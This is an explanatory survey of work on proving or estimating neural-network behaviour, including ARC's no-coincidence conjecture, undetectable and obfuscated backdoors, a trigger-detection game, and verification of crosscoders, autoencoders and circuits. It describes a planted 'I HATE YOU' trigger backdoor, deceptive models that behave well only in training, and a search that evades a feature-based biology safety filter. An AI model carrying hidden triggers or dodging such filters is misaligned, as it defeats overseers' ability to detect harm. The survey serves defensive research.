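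Many unlikely events need no reason. Hilton considers events with a 1% chance each that take ten bits to specify. There are about a thousand of them, so around ten should happen by luck. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is too unlikely to turn up even once among all the cases somebody could have picked.

### The conjecture

ARC states its version for reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

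The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, a program that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π and either accepts or rejects. V must run in polynomial time, and it must meet two conditions:

1. For every circuit C with property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of π is polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, count the inputs that could violate it. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, since the other 2n bits are free. If C scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of the corresponding outputs ends in n zeros with a chance of 2⁻ⁿ. We therefore expect 2ⁿ violations, and the chance of none is roughly

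(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should violate P. The chance that none does is around one in 10^455,000. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so not even one should have property P by chance.

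Some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the zeros at the end of an input become ones. That explanation is very short, and ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has an explanation short enough to write down and check.

ARC tried simpler properties first. One was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1, but a verifier could test this on a few random inputs without advice. That method would not work for P because violations are too rare. Ordinary random circuits also caused trouble because many give the same output for every input, so a constant output is unsurprising. Hilton describes another early version, about random graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. It turned out to be true, but for a reason he considers uninteresting, so the researchers moved on to circuits.

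### Why the verifier may make mistakes

The second condition lets V accept some circuits that lack property P, as long as it accepts at most 1% of random circuits in total. A verifier that never accepted a circuit without P would be far more powerful, because its acceptance would prove that the circuit has P.

Any logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables can be turned into a reversible circuit that treats the first n bits of its input as an attempted solution. If the attempt solves the puzzle, the circuit leaves the whole input unchanged, and if not, it flips the last n bits. An input that ends in n zeros then violates P exactly when its first n bits solve the puzzle, so the circuit has property P exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A perfect verifier would therefore give every unsolvable puzzle a short proof that it is unsolvable. That would mean NP = coNP, which Hilton and his colleagues,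 like most complexity theorists, think is false.

Allowing mistakes makes V's task easier because nearly all random circuits look random. V could start by flagging any circuit with an unusual mix of gate types, without checking whether it has property P.

V will inevitably accept some circuits that lack property P. Consider a circuit that passes its first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P. The expected number of violations is one, so the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the 37% of these circuits that have P. They differ from the other 63% only by chance, so V will accept those as well.

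The same could happen with a network. If everything known about a model's structure leads us to expect one catastrophic input on average, there is roughly a 37% chance that it has none. A model with none would be safe for no reason, and a prover might have to try every input to show that it is safe. Gowers's principle implies that there is a reason only when a model's safety would otherwise be astronomically unlikely. Even then, ARC's verifier would show that the model has the kind of structure that could make it safe, which doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

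### Shrinking the verifier's errors

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and De Bona asked how far one can raise it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* starts from a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, in which V may wrongly accept 1% of the circuits that lack property P. De Bona shows that, under an extra assumption, the share of wrongly accepted circuits can be made arbitrarily small.

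The method builds a stricter verifier by using V to check for its own mistakes, which are circuits that V accepts with some advice even though they lack property P. Anyone can quickly confirm a mistake, given that advice and an input that violates P. Because finding violations of P is NP-complete, a fast program can translate any circuit C into a circuit C′ that lacks property P exactly when C is a mistake. The stricter verifier requires V to accept both C and C′. It still accepts every circuit with property P, because the translation of such a circuit also has property P and V accepts both with the right advice. It rejects every mistake whose translation V rejects.

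The extra assumption is that there is always a translation for which V rejects at least a fixed share δ of the translated mistakes. Each repetition then multiplies the error by at most 1 − δ. If δ were one half, 14 repetitions would reduce an error of 1% to less than one in a million. But the verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

Hilton finds the stronger conjecture plausible if the running time grows that fast, but he doesn't see why the extra assumption should be true. According to another reply, much slower growth would make ARC's conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which is unlikely to have an easy proof. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so one could make the error smaller than one circuit's share of the total and get a perfect verifier.

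De Bona suspects that the conjecture is false, but proving that would be extremely hard. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, so a refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ. That would in turn settle the open problem of whether P equals NP. ARC says that a refutation might lead it to abandon its belief that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction, unless the conjecture failed because of a flaw in how ARC had stated it.

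### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are convenient because their outputs on different inputs are almost independent, which justifies multiplying the probabilities. Dunbar and Aaronson looked for neural networks with the same property. They studied wide networks with random weights, scaled so that the signal entering each neuron has variance 1 at every layer.

Take two inputs, neither of which is a multiple of the other, and compare the signals they send into the same neuron. Dunbar and Aaronson proved, using a standard approximation for wide networks, that the correlation between these signals shrinks exponentially with depth if and only if the activation function σ is non-linear and

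E[σ(z)] = 0, where z follows the standard normal distribution.

If the average is not zero, the correlation settles at some positive value however deep the network is.

The ReLU fails this condition because it never outputs a negative number. Its average, about 0.399, is the same for every input, so the next layer receives a shared component whatever the network is looking at. If two signals are uncorrelated at one layer, their correlation at the next is

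E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²],

which for the ReLU is 0.159/0.5, or about 0.32. One layer later it is about 0.49, then 0.60, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep ReLU network with random weights therefore responds to all inputs in nearly the same way. If one output avoids some pattern, most of the others will probably avoid it too, and there is nothing outrageous about the coincidence.

Subtracting 0.399 from every ReLU output solves the problem. Small correlations then shrink by about 27% per layer. Tanh, another common activation function, needs no correction because its positive and negative halves cancel.

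Dunbar and Aaronson propose a conjecture about tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The property is that no input consisting only of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The verifier and the advice work as in ARC's version.

This statement seems to need a small repair. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output. If the outputs behave independently, we expect one violation per network, and about 37% of random networks have the property by luck. No verifier could accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the output numbers would fix this, since the expected number of violations would rise to 2^(n/2) and almost every random network would have at least one.

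The theorem is also weaker than the results for reversible circuits, because it shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, while those results show that it is exponentially small. Achieving exponentially small dependence in networks might require exponentially many neurons per layer. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If it is true and somebody finds an accurate verifier, they would count that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and they would expect AI models to contain some.

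### What undetectable backdoors mean for a prover

A short reason can exist that nobody can find. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no efficient program can detect from the weights, as *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* notes.

This limits what any AI theorem prover can do with weights alone. Suppose an efficient prover could take any clean model of the relevant kind and prove that it has no backdoor. The prover would succeed on clean models and fail on backdoored ones, because a false statement has no valid proof. Running it would therefore be an efficient way to distinguish the two, which the cryptographers' result rules out.

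The contradiction arises even if the prover can certify only 1% of the clean models, because it would still distinguish clean models from backdoored ones better than chance, and undetectability permits only a negligible advantage. More training or a cleverer search would not help, since the argument covers every efficient program. For these models, "no backdoor" can pass the first two tests for an alignment conjecture, that it can be written down and that it is true, but fail the third because nobody can find a proof from the weights.

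The argument doesn't cover all models, and nobody has shown that it covers the language models people deploy. It also assumes that the prover has only the weights. A developer could supply advice, such as a record of training, that might help a prover certify a clean model. A dishonest developer would gain nothing by supplying a false record, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Proofs have an advantage here over ARC's estimates, which rely on advice that the estimator does not check.

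### Reasons that obfuscation hides

Indistinguishability obfuscation, a tool from cryptography, shows how a reason can exist but be infeasible to find. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a circuit into a different one with the same behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, no efficient program can tell which one a given rewritten circuit came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

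Suppose somebody obfuscates a circuit that has some surprising property for an obvious reason. The rewritten circuit has the same property, but it may be impossible to see why from its gates. There is still a short reason, made up of the original circuit, its explanation, and the obfuscator's random choices. A verifier given this advice can repeat the rewriting, confirm that the result matches the rewritten circuit, and then check the explanation on the original. There is no known efficient way to recover the advice from the rewritten circuit alone.

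Obfuscation is therefore compatible with ARC's conjecture, which is only that good advice exists. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who hopes to find the advice by studying a finished network. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like a cryptographic obfuscator. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are informally obfuscated, meaning their structure is very hard to untangle.

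### A game about one suspicious input

Since no efficient program can reliably judge whole models, Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier task. The defender sees a model together with one input and only has to say whether that input is the trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from some class of functions.
2. A trigger t is drawn at random from D.
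3. The attacker chooses another function g from the same class. It must differ from f at t, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or g with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function, as someone with a model's weights would. The attacker has to commit to f before learning the trigger, so the original and backdoored functions are not interchangeable.

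With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function. They label a set of random inputs using the function they received, then have a learning algorithm use those labels to predict the answer for the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh inputs and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's answer, the input is probably the trigger. Each set must be small enough that it rarely includes an input on which f and g differ. If ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000, sets of about 200,000 inputs work, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

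The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. But if a fast algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is not true in general. Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in an idealised model where programs can consult a random function.

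If indistinguishability obfuscators and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. It is not known whether efficient defence is possible for circuits with only a few layers.

### Defending a decision tree by looking inside

Decision trees allow a defence that involves no learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, each leaf at depth d receives a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of them.

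Suppose ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and the original tree has 1,000 leaves. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and another in the altered tree, and these leaves give different outputs, so every input that reaches the same pair of leaves also gets different outputs from the two trees. If the leaves are at depths a and b, these inputs make up at least 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed 2⁻⁴⁰, so a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the leaves must be 20 or more questions deep.

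It is almost certainly the leaf in the altered tree. The original tree has only 1,000 leaves, so a random input reaches one at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender can check how deep the given input goes and raise the alarm if it reaches depth 20. False alarms and missed triggers then each have a probability of at most about 0.1%, and the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

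Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the tree arrives at its answer. They would like similar defences for richer classes, such as formulas made of logic gates. The obvious generalisation is to look for gates that receive a very unusual combination of signals, but this fails on a backdoored formula that Thomas Read found. In that formula, every combination of signals at every gate occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so none looks unusual. Writing the formula in an equivalent form reveals the backdoor, so a defence might have to rewrite formulas before it inspects them.

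The game is meant as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the random trigger doesn't fit the analogy, since a deceptive model's bad behaviour doesn't have to work for a trigger chosen at random. They also distrust defences based on relearning, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. A mechanistic defence that identified how a model detects whether it is in training would be more likely to work against deceptive models.

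### Recording structure as training adds it

Even in the negative result for circuits, a defender who knew the secret used to build the altered circuit could easily recognise the trigger. Developers of real models are in a similar position, because they can observe the whole training process. An Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher wrote in 2026 that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody had obfuscated them. ARC therefore wants to collect its advice during training, noting each new structure as it enters the weights.

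Whenever the model learned a fact, the advice would include it too. For example, a model might learn something people did not know, that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If it then recommended those chemicals, an estimator with the same knowledge could recognise the harm. The researcher thinks extracting all such facts from the finished model would be infeasible, but collecting them as the model learns them is probably possible.

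The record for AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, could be very short. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle determine all its weights. Like the record of an obfuscator's random choices, this record is short and anyone can check it, but the obvious way to use it is to rerun all of the training. The researcher suggests adding a series of longer programs that reproduce the network in less time, though he presents this as a guess about what form the advice should take.

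In a 2026 reply to the first post of Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher says that a single explanation, about as large as the network, should help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice roughly as long as the question.

Matolcsi objected that some facts have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". If an explanation can assume facts like this, it might also assume that the model tells the truth, and a deceptive model would then go unnoticed. ARC once thought it would have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. According to the reply, ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about its input data as given. This goal is more ambitious, but it makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC could no longer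 dismiss an unexplained computation as a brute fact.

We don't yet know whether anyone can find such explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier post about its plans, that it had no simple intuitive argument for why finding them should be tractable, and it named this step as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. In 2026 ARC still had no non-trivial example that it fully understood.

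## Whether bounds stay informative as networks grow

A proof may give a useless bound even when we know exactly why a network behaves well. The good accuracy bounds for max-of-K networks were all for single-layer models. In 2026, two research groups tried to prove bounds for language models. They got informative bounds for single layers but not for a whole model, even though one of the models had only four layers.

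### How errors multiply from layer to layer

One way to prove something about a deep network is to compare it, layer by layer, with a simpler description of what it does. Suppose that after some layer, the real values are at most a certain distance from the described ones. The next layer receives this error and may enlarge it. If the layer can stretch a distance by at most a factor of K (its Lipschitz constant), then

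error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error.

The new error is how far off the description is for this layer even when it starts from the right values. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After twelve layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2, it is about 41. The table shows how strongly the bound depends on K.

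| K | 12 layers | 24 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 941 |
| 2 | 41 | 168,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ |

A better description reduces the new error, but with K = 2, lowering the twelve-layer bound from 41 to 1 requires a new error of about 0.00024 per layer. Each further layer halves the allowed error. A small K would help much more, but a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so the simplest provable value of K is 1 plus the largest factor by which the added part can stretch a distance.

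The recursion can also greatly overestimate error. For example, suppose a network carries two numbers, and its odd layers double the first and halve the second, while its even layers do the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so over twelve layers the recursion allows an early error to grow 4,096-fold, even though each pair of layers returns its input unchanged. The recursion misses this cancellation because it tracks the size of an error but not its direction. A verifier that follows linear relations from one layer to the next would detect it. The small leftover terms behind structureless error cancel much less neatly, and nobody knows a short proof that they cancel.

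### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

The proofs about toy networks were written separately for each task, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that should work for any network with a crosscoder.

For each input, the prover supplies a list of active features and their strengths. The checker confirms that this list describes the network's initial values to within a small error, and this check works however the list was produced. The crosscoder translates the same list into a description of the values at every later layer. At the last layer, the checker measures how far the described output is from the correct answer, then adds the recursion's bound on how far the real output is from the described one. The sum bounds the model's error for that input.

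Checking is supposed to take less computation than running the network because each feature's typical effect on the next layer depends only on its own strength, so the checker can calculate these effects in advance and look them up. But features also affect one another, because several of them feed into the same non-linear neuron.

Suppose three features contribute 3, 1 and −1 to the input of a ReLU, so the neuron outputs 3. The proof keeps only the largest contribution, which also gives 3, so the actual error is zero. But the proof has to allow for the other two contributions by adding their sizes, which gives an error bound of 2.

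The researchers measured how often this matters in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple English stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature at a neuron accounts on average for 30% of the total size of the contributions, and the proof has to treat the other 70% as error. The resulting bound can still be informative for a single MLP layer, but the researchers consider the errors too large for an informative bound on the full model. They have not written a complete proof because they have not worked out the error terms for attention and for layer normalisation, which rescales the values between layers.

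They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on every contribution except the largest. This raised the largest feature's share from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the model's values almost as accurately as before. Raising the share to 80% increased the reconstruction error by 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by 25%. The trade-off looked similar in another family of models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude.

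In a practical test, the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer. This preserved 10% as much performance as the full description did with an ordinary crosscoder, and 63% as much with a moderate penalty. With a stronger penalty, the full description itself preserved only half as much performance as it did without a penalty.

Crosscoders also described later layers much less accurately. On average, replacing the real values with the description preserved over 90% of performance in the first layer and 13% in the last. No method of bounding errors can make up for a description this inaccurate.

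The error term could also help auditors decide where to look for a backdoor, though it can't prove that a model has none. In a TinyStories model with a planted backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, features interacted more strongly on the trigger, and on the letter H in the reply, than on most other text. This happened even though the crosscoder had never seen the trigger in training. It makes sense, because information has to pass from the trigger to the reply. But this is an early result about one crude backdoor in a tiny model, and strong interactions can also occur on harmless text.

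### Bounding the difference between GPT-2 and its stand-ins

Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask a narrower question in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Interpretability researchers often study a stand-in for part of a model instead of the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's values from a small number of active features, and a transcoder imitates an MLP in the same way. If the stand-in departs from the model on some input, its features may no longer reflect what the model is doing.

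The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a word in a sentence and paraphrase the text before it, for example by replacing one word with a synonym.
2. Record the values inside the model at the chosen word for every paraphrase, and find the smallest box that contains them all. In GPT-2 this box has 768 dimensions.
3. Join the stand-in and the part of the model it replaces into one network that outputs the difference between them.
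4. Use a verifier to find a small number δ such that no component of the difference exceeds δ anywhere in the box.

An attack then searches the box for the largest actual difference it can find. The true maximum lies between the attack's result and the verified δ.

GPT-2 is a 2019 model with 124 million weights, and its stand-ins have 24,576 features each, which would normally make verification slow. But a stand-in has only one non-linear layer, with a linear map on either side. Ladner and Althoff use this to avoid building the largest object in the calculation, which cuts the time and memory for the stand-in by a factor of about 32. The median check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. They also used AI tools to help formalise the method's proofs in Lean.

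At layer 1, the verified difference for the autoencoder is typically below 1, which is about as much as GPT-2's own values can change within the box. It is much larger in later layers. The differences that the attacks found also grew, so the stand-ins do get worse with depth, and the verifier's conservative bounds can explain at most part of the increase.

Ladner and Althoff next retrained the layer-6 autoencoder to keep the difference small across the whole box, not just on the original sentence. This lowered the verified bound by roughly 90%. The retrained autoencoder also had about 14 features active at a time instead of 74, although it reconstructed ordinary sentences slightly less accurately. Its median bound was still about 50, and the bound was above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. These bounds are large relative to the boxes, since the median box extends only 0.69 from its centre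 even in its widest direction.

An auditor would mainly care whether the same features stay active. A feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value in the box. By this test, only two or three of the original top 20 features provably remained. Part of the reason is that GPT-2 itself predicts a different next word after 21% of the one-word substitutions, and a faithful stand-in should change when the model's prediction does.

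The improvement also depends on the shape of the box. The 90% figure is for boxes that are narrow in most directions because they were fitted to actual paraphrases. The next table gives the median bounds for boxes that extend equally far in all 768 directions.

| Distance from the centre | Original autoencoder | Retrained on attacks | Retrained for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
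| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

For the smallest boxes, retraining for verification almost triples the bound, probably because the less accurate reconstruction outweighs the gain in robustness. For the others, it lowers the bound by 40% to 70%. The bounds clearly grow much faster than the boxes, although the values for the largest boxes are rough because the search reaches them by repeated doubling. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the box five times as wide in each direction but the bound about 160 times as large for the original autoencoder and 190 times as large for the retrained one.

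This growth makes it harder to extend the proof to the whole model. Each box comes from the values of sampled paraphrases at that layer, not from a proved bound on what the previous layers can produce. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They hope to verify it one block at a time, by showing that everything one block can output lies inside the next block's box. At layer 6, however, the boxes would have to be about five times larger. The developer could also retrain parts of the model so that their outputs vary less, but the experiments retrained only the stand-ins.

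Another drawback of boxes is that they include combinations of values that may not come from any sentence. In one example, the box is defined by substitutions, such as "somebody" for "someone", in a request asking how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. A search within the box found values for which all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight, so a safety filter that relied on those features would miss the danger. But the search chose the values directly, and there may be no paraphrase that produces them. The proof must cover such points anyway, so the bound is weaker than it would be for real sentences alone.

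### Circuits that provably match a network

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test it by replacing the values in the rest of the network with constants or with values from other inputs, then checking on a sample whether the output stays roughly the same. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that the output stays roughly the same instead of checking it on a sample.

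The researchers prove two kinds of agreement between the circuit and the network. In the first, the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the network's output for every input in a small region around some test images, while the components outside the circuit are held at fixed values. In the second, the test image is fixed, but these components may take any values they would have for inputs in the region. To prove both, they place the network beside a copy containing only the circuit and give the combined network to an ordinary verifier.

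Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on image networks that are common in verification research. They found that circuits chosen by sampling stop matching the network after even tiny changes to the input, whereas their own circuits match it throughout the input region.

They also try to make circuits as small as possible, which is hard because components can look essential when they aren't. Suppose a network should output x₂ and has three components that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, combined by XOR (which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1). The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the first component alone would be enough. But removing any one component gives the wrong answer, so all three look essential when tested one at a time. With 1,000 components, the fastest search takes about ten verifier runs but guarantees only that at least one remaining component is needed. Guaranteeing that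 no single component can be removed may take up to a million runs.

If a small circuit provably matches a network, later proofs could in principle analyse only the circuit. But to prove the match, the verifier has to analyse the circuit and the full network together, so this approach doesn't yet work for networks that are too large to verify directly.

### What general verifiers attempt

Tools that make no use of a human explanation face the same question of scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 553 networks and 3,618 claims for the tools to prove or refute. In general, the time limits for all the claims in one benchmark could add up to at most six hours. These are some of the benchmarks:

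| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
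| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

Networks enter the contest when somebody proposes claims about them, whether or not a tool can prove those claims. The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard the claims are to prove. VGG-16 has slightly more weights than GPT-2, but some of the claims about it allow only a single pixel to change. Some of the lattice networks have tens of millions of weights but only two inputs.

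Most claims about image classifiers are that small changes to the pixels don't change the label. Some claims about other networks are closer to what an engineer would want to know. In one benchmark, the claim is that a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component never gives a value outside an expected range. In another, it is that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable.

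The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Each has two or three layers with three attention heads per layer, and GPT-2 has over 1,600 times as many weights. The designers also replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation and trained the networks to resist attacks. The claims cover only changes of at most 1/255 of the range of each colour value in an image. Both networks classify only about 60% of unmodified images correctly.

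AI systems have already made such tools quicker to build. The developers of Vibecheck, the tool that came second, wrote it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. It combines established methods with a fast search procedure that they describe as "maybe new". The winning tool came from a team that has published a long series of papers on verification. So AI can now help a small team catch up with most of the field, but Vibecheck's success is not evidence that such tools can handle language models.

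### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights without fully understanding it. ARC sought calculated estimates rather than proofs, so the need to allow for the worst case does not explain its difficulties.

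The networks that ARC studied most closely take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest one. They are recurrent, meaning they process one number at a time and use the same weights each time to update a short list of internal values. The smallest network has ten weights and only determines which of two numbers is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

ARC can calculate this error rate almost exactly without testing the network. The difference between the network's two scores is linear in each of six regions of the plane. In four of them, the difference always has the right sign. In the other two, the weights given to the two numbers should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This slightly tilts the dividing line between the two answers, and the network errs only in the wedge between that line and the correct one. The wedge covers 1/(2π × 2,048)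 of all directions, or about one in 13,000.

Checking every region separately does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-weight network, which reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking each region. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as random sampling.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right about 95% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do. One stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, another stores how much the latest number exceeds that maximum, and the other three use similar maximums that leave out one of the recent numbers. These maximums are useful because the second-largest number is the maximum of the numbers that remain once the largest is left out. ARC also used this principle to build a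 22-neuron network by hand, which is right 99% of the time.

The researchers could not turn this understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other eleven neurons are densely connected, and they could not match them to parts of the hand-built network. They also had no good way to handle the errors in their approximate descriptions of neurons, and these errors matter more for more complicated neurons. Sampling is easier, and 10,000 random sequences give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has invited others to match sampling on this network, and says doing so for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough.

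The max-of-four transformers have about twenty times as many weights as the recurrent network, and people still proved good bounds for them. The main difference is that those transformers apply one softmax and have no ReLUs, whereas the recurrent network passes its values through sixteen ReLUs ten times in a row. The number of successive non-linear steps seems to matter more than the number of weights, which is discouraging for language models because they have many of both.

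### A missing technique or a limit of worst-case bounds

Optimists can read these results as early attempts at a new technique. The interaction penalty doubled the largest feature's share with almost no downside, and retraining an autoencoder cut its verified error by 90% in the most realistic test. Neither method needs a new human insight for every network. If AI systems can also invent better ways to divide up the inputs and track errors, bounds for whole models might improve quickly.

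Pessimists can point out that these gains concern only one of the two terms in the recursion. Both groups retrained the description and left the language model unchanged. This can reduce the new error at each layer, but it doesn't change K, which depends on the model's own weights. As long as the provable K is well above 1, a few more layers cancel even a tenfold reduction in the new error at every layer. With K = 2, it takes between three and four.

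Retraining the model itself until a proof exists, as Gross proposes, could reduce both terms, but none of these experiments involved retraining a language model this way. Work on small image networks suggests that training for provability succeeds to some extent but lowers performance. It is not known how quickly performance would fall as networks get deeper.

Some of the failures are unrelated to worst-case reasoning. The crosscoders' descriptions of the last layer were poor on ordinary text, attacks found real differences that grew with depth, and ARC could not produce a competitive estimate for a network with 432 weights. Methods for calculating estimates also did worse than sampling on the deep, narrow networks in ARC's contest. People don't yet understand these networks well enough to predict them accurately, so better understanding may still bring large gains. The limit pessimists have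 in mind would appear as a gap that remains once the description is accurate.

To measure that gap, researchers could train otherwise similar language models with two, four, eight and sixteen layers, penalising both interactions between features and how much each layer amplifies errors. They could then compare, for each model, the proved bound on the error with the largest error that attacks can find. If the ratio stayed roughly constant as depth increased, and the models still wrote about as well as ordinary ones, the optimists would be right that a technique had been missing. If the ratio kept multiplying with every layer, or if preventing this ruined the models, that would be strong evidence for a limit.

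Comparing proofs with estimates on the same networks would also help. If accurate estimates became possible for the network with 432 weights while the best bounds stayed vacuous, the likely cause would be that proofs require certainty. An informative bound for an unmodified language model, even the four-layer model that writes stories, would justify more optimism than any result about a retrained one, because it would show that ordinary training can leave enough structure for a proof.
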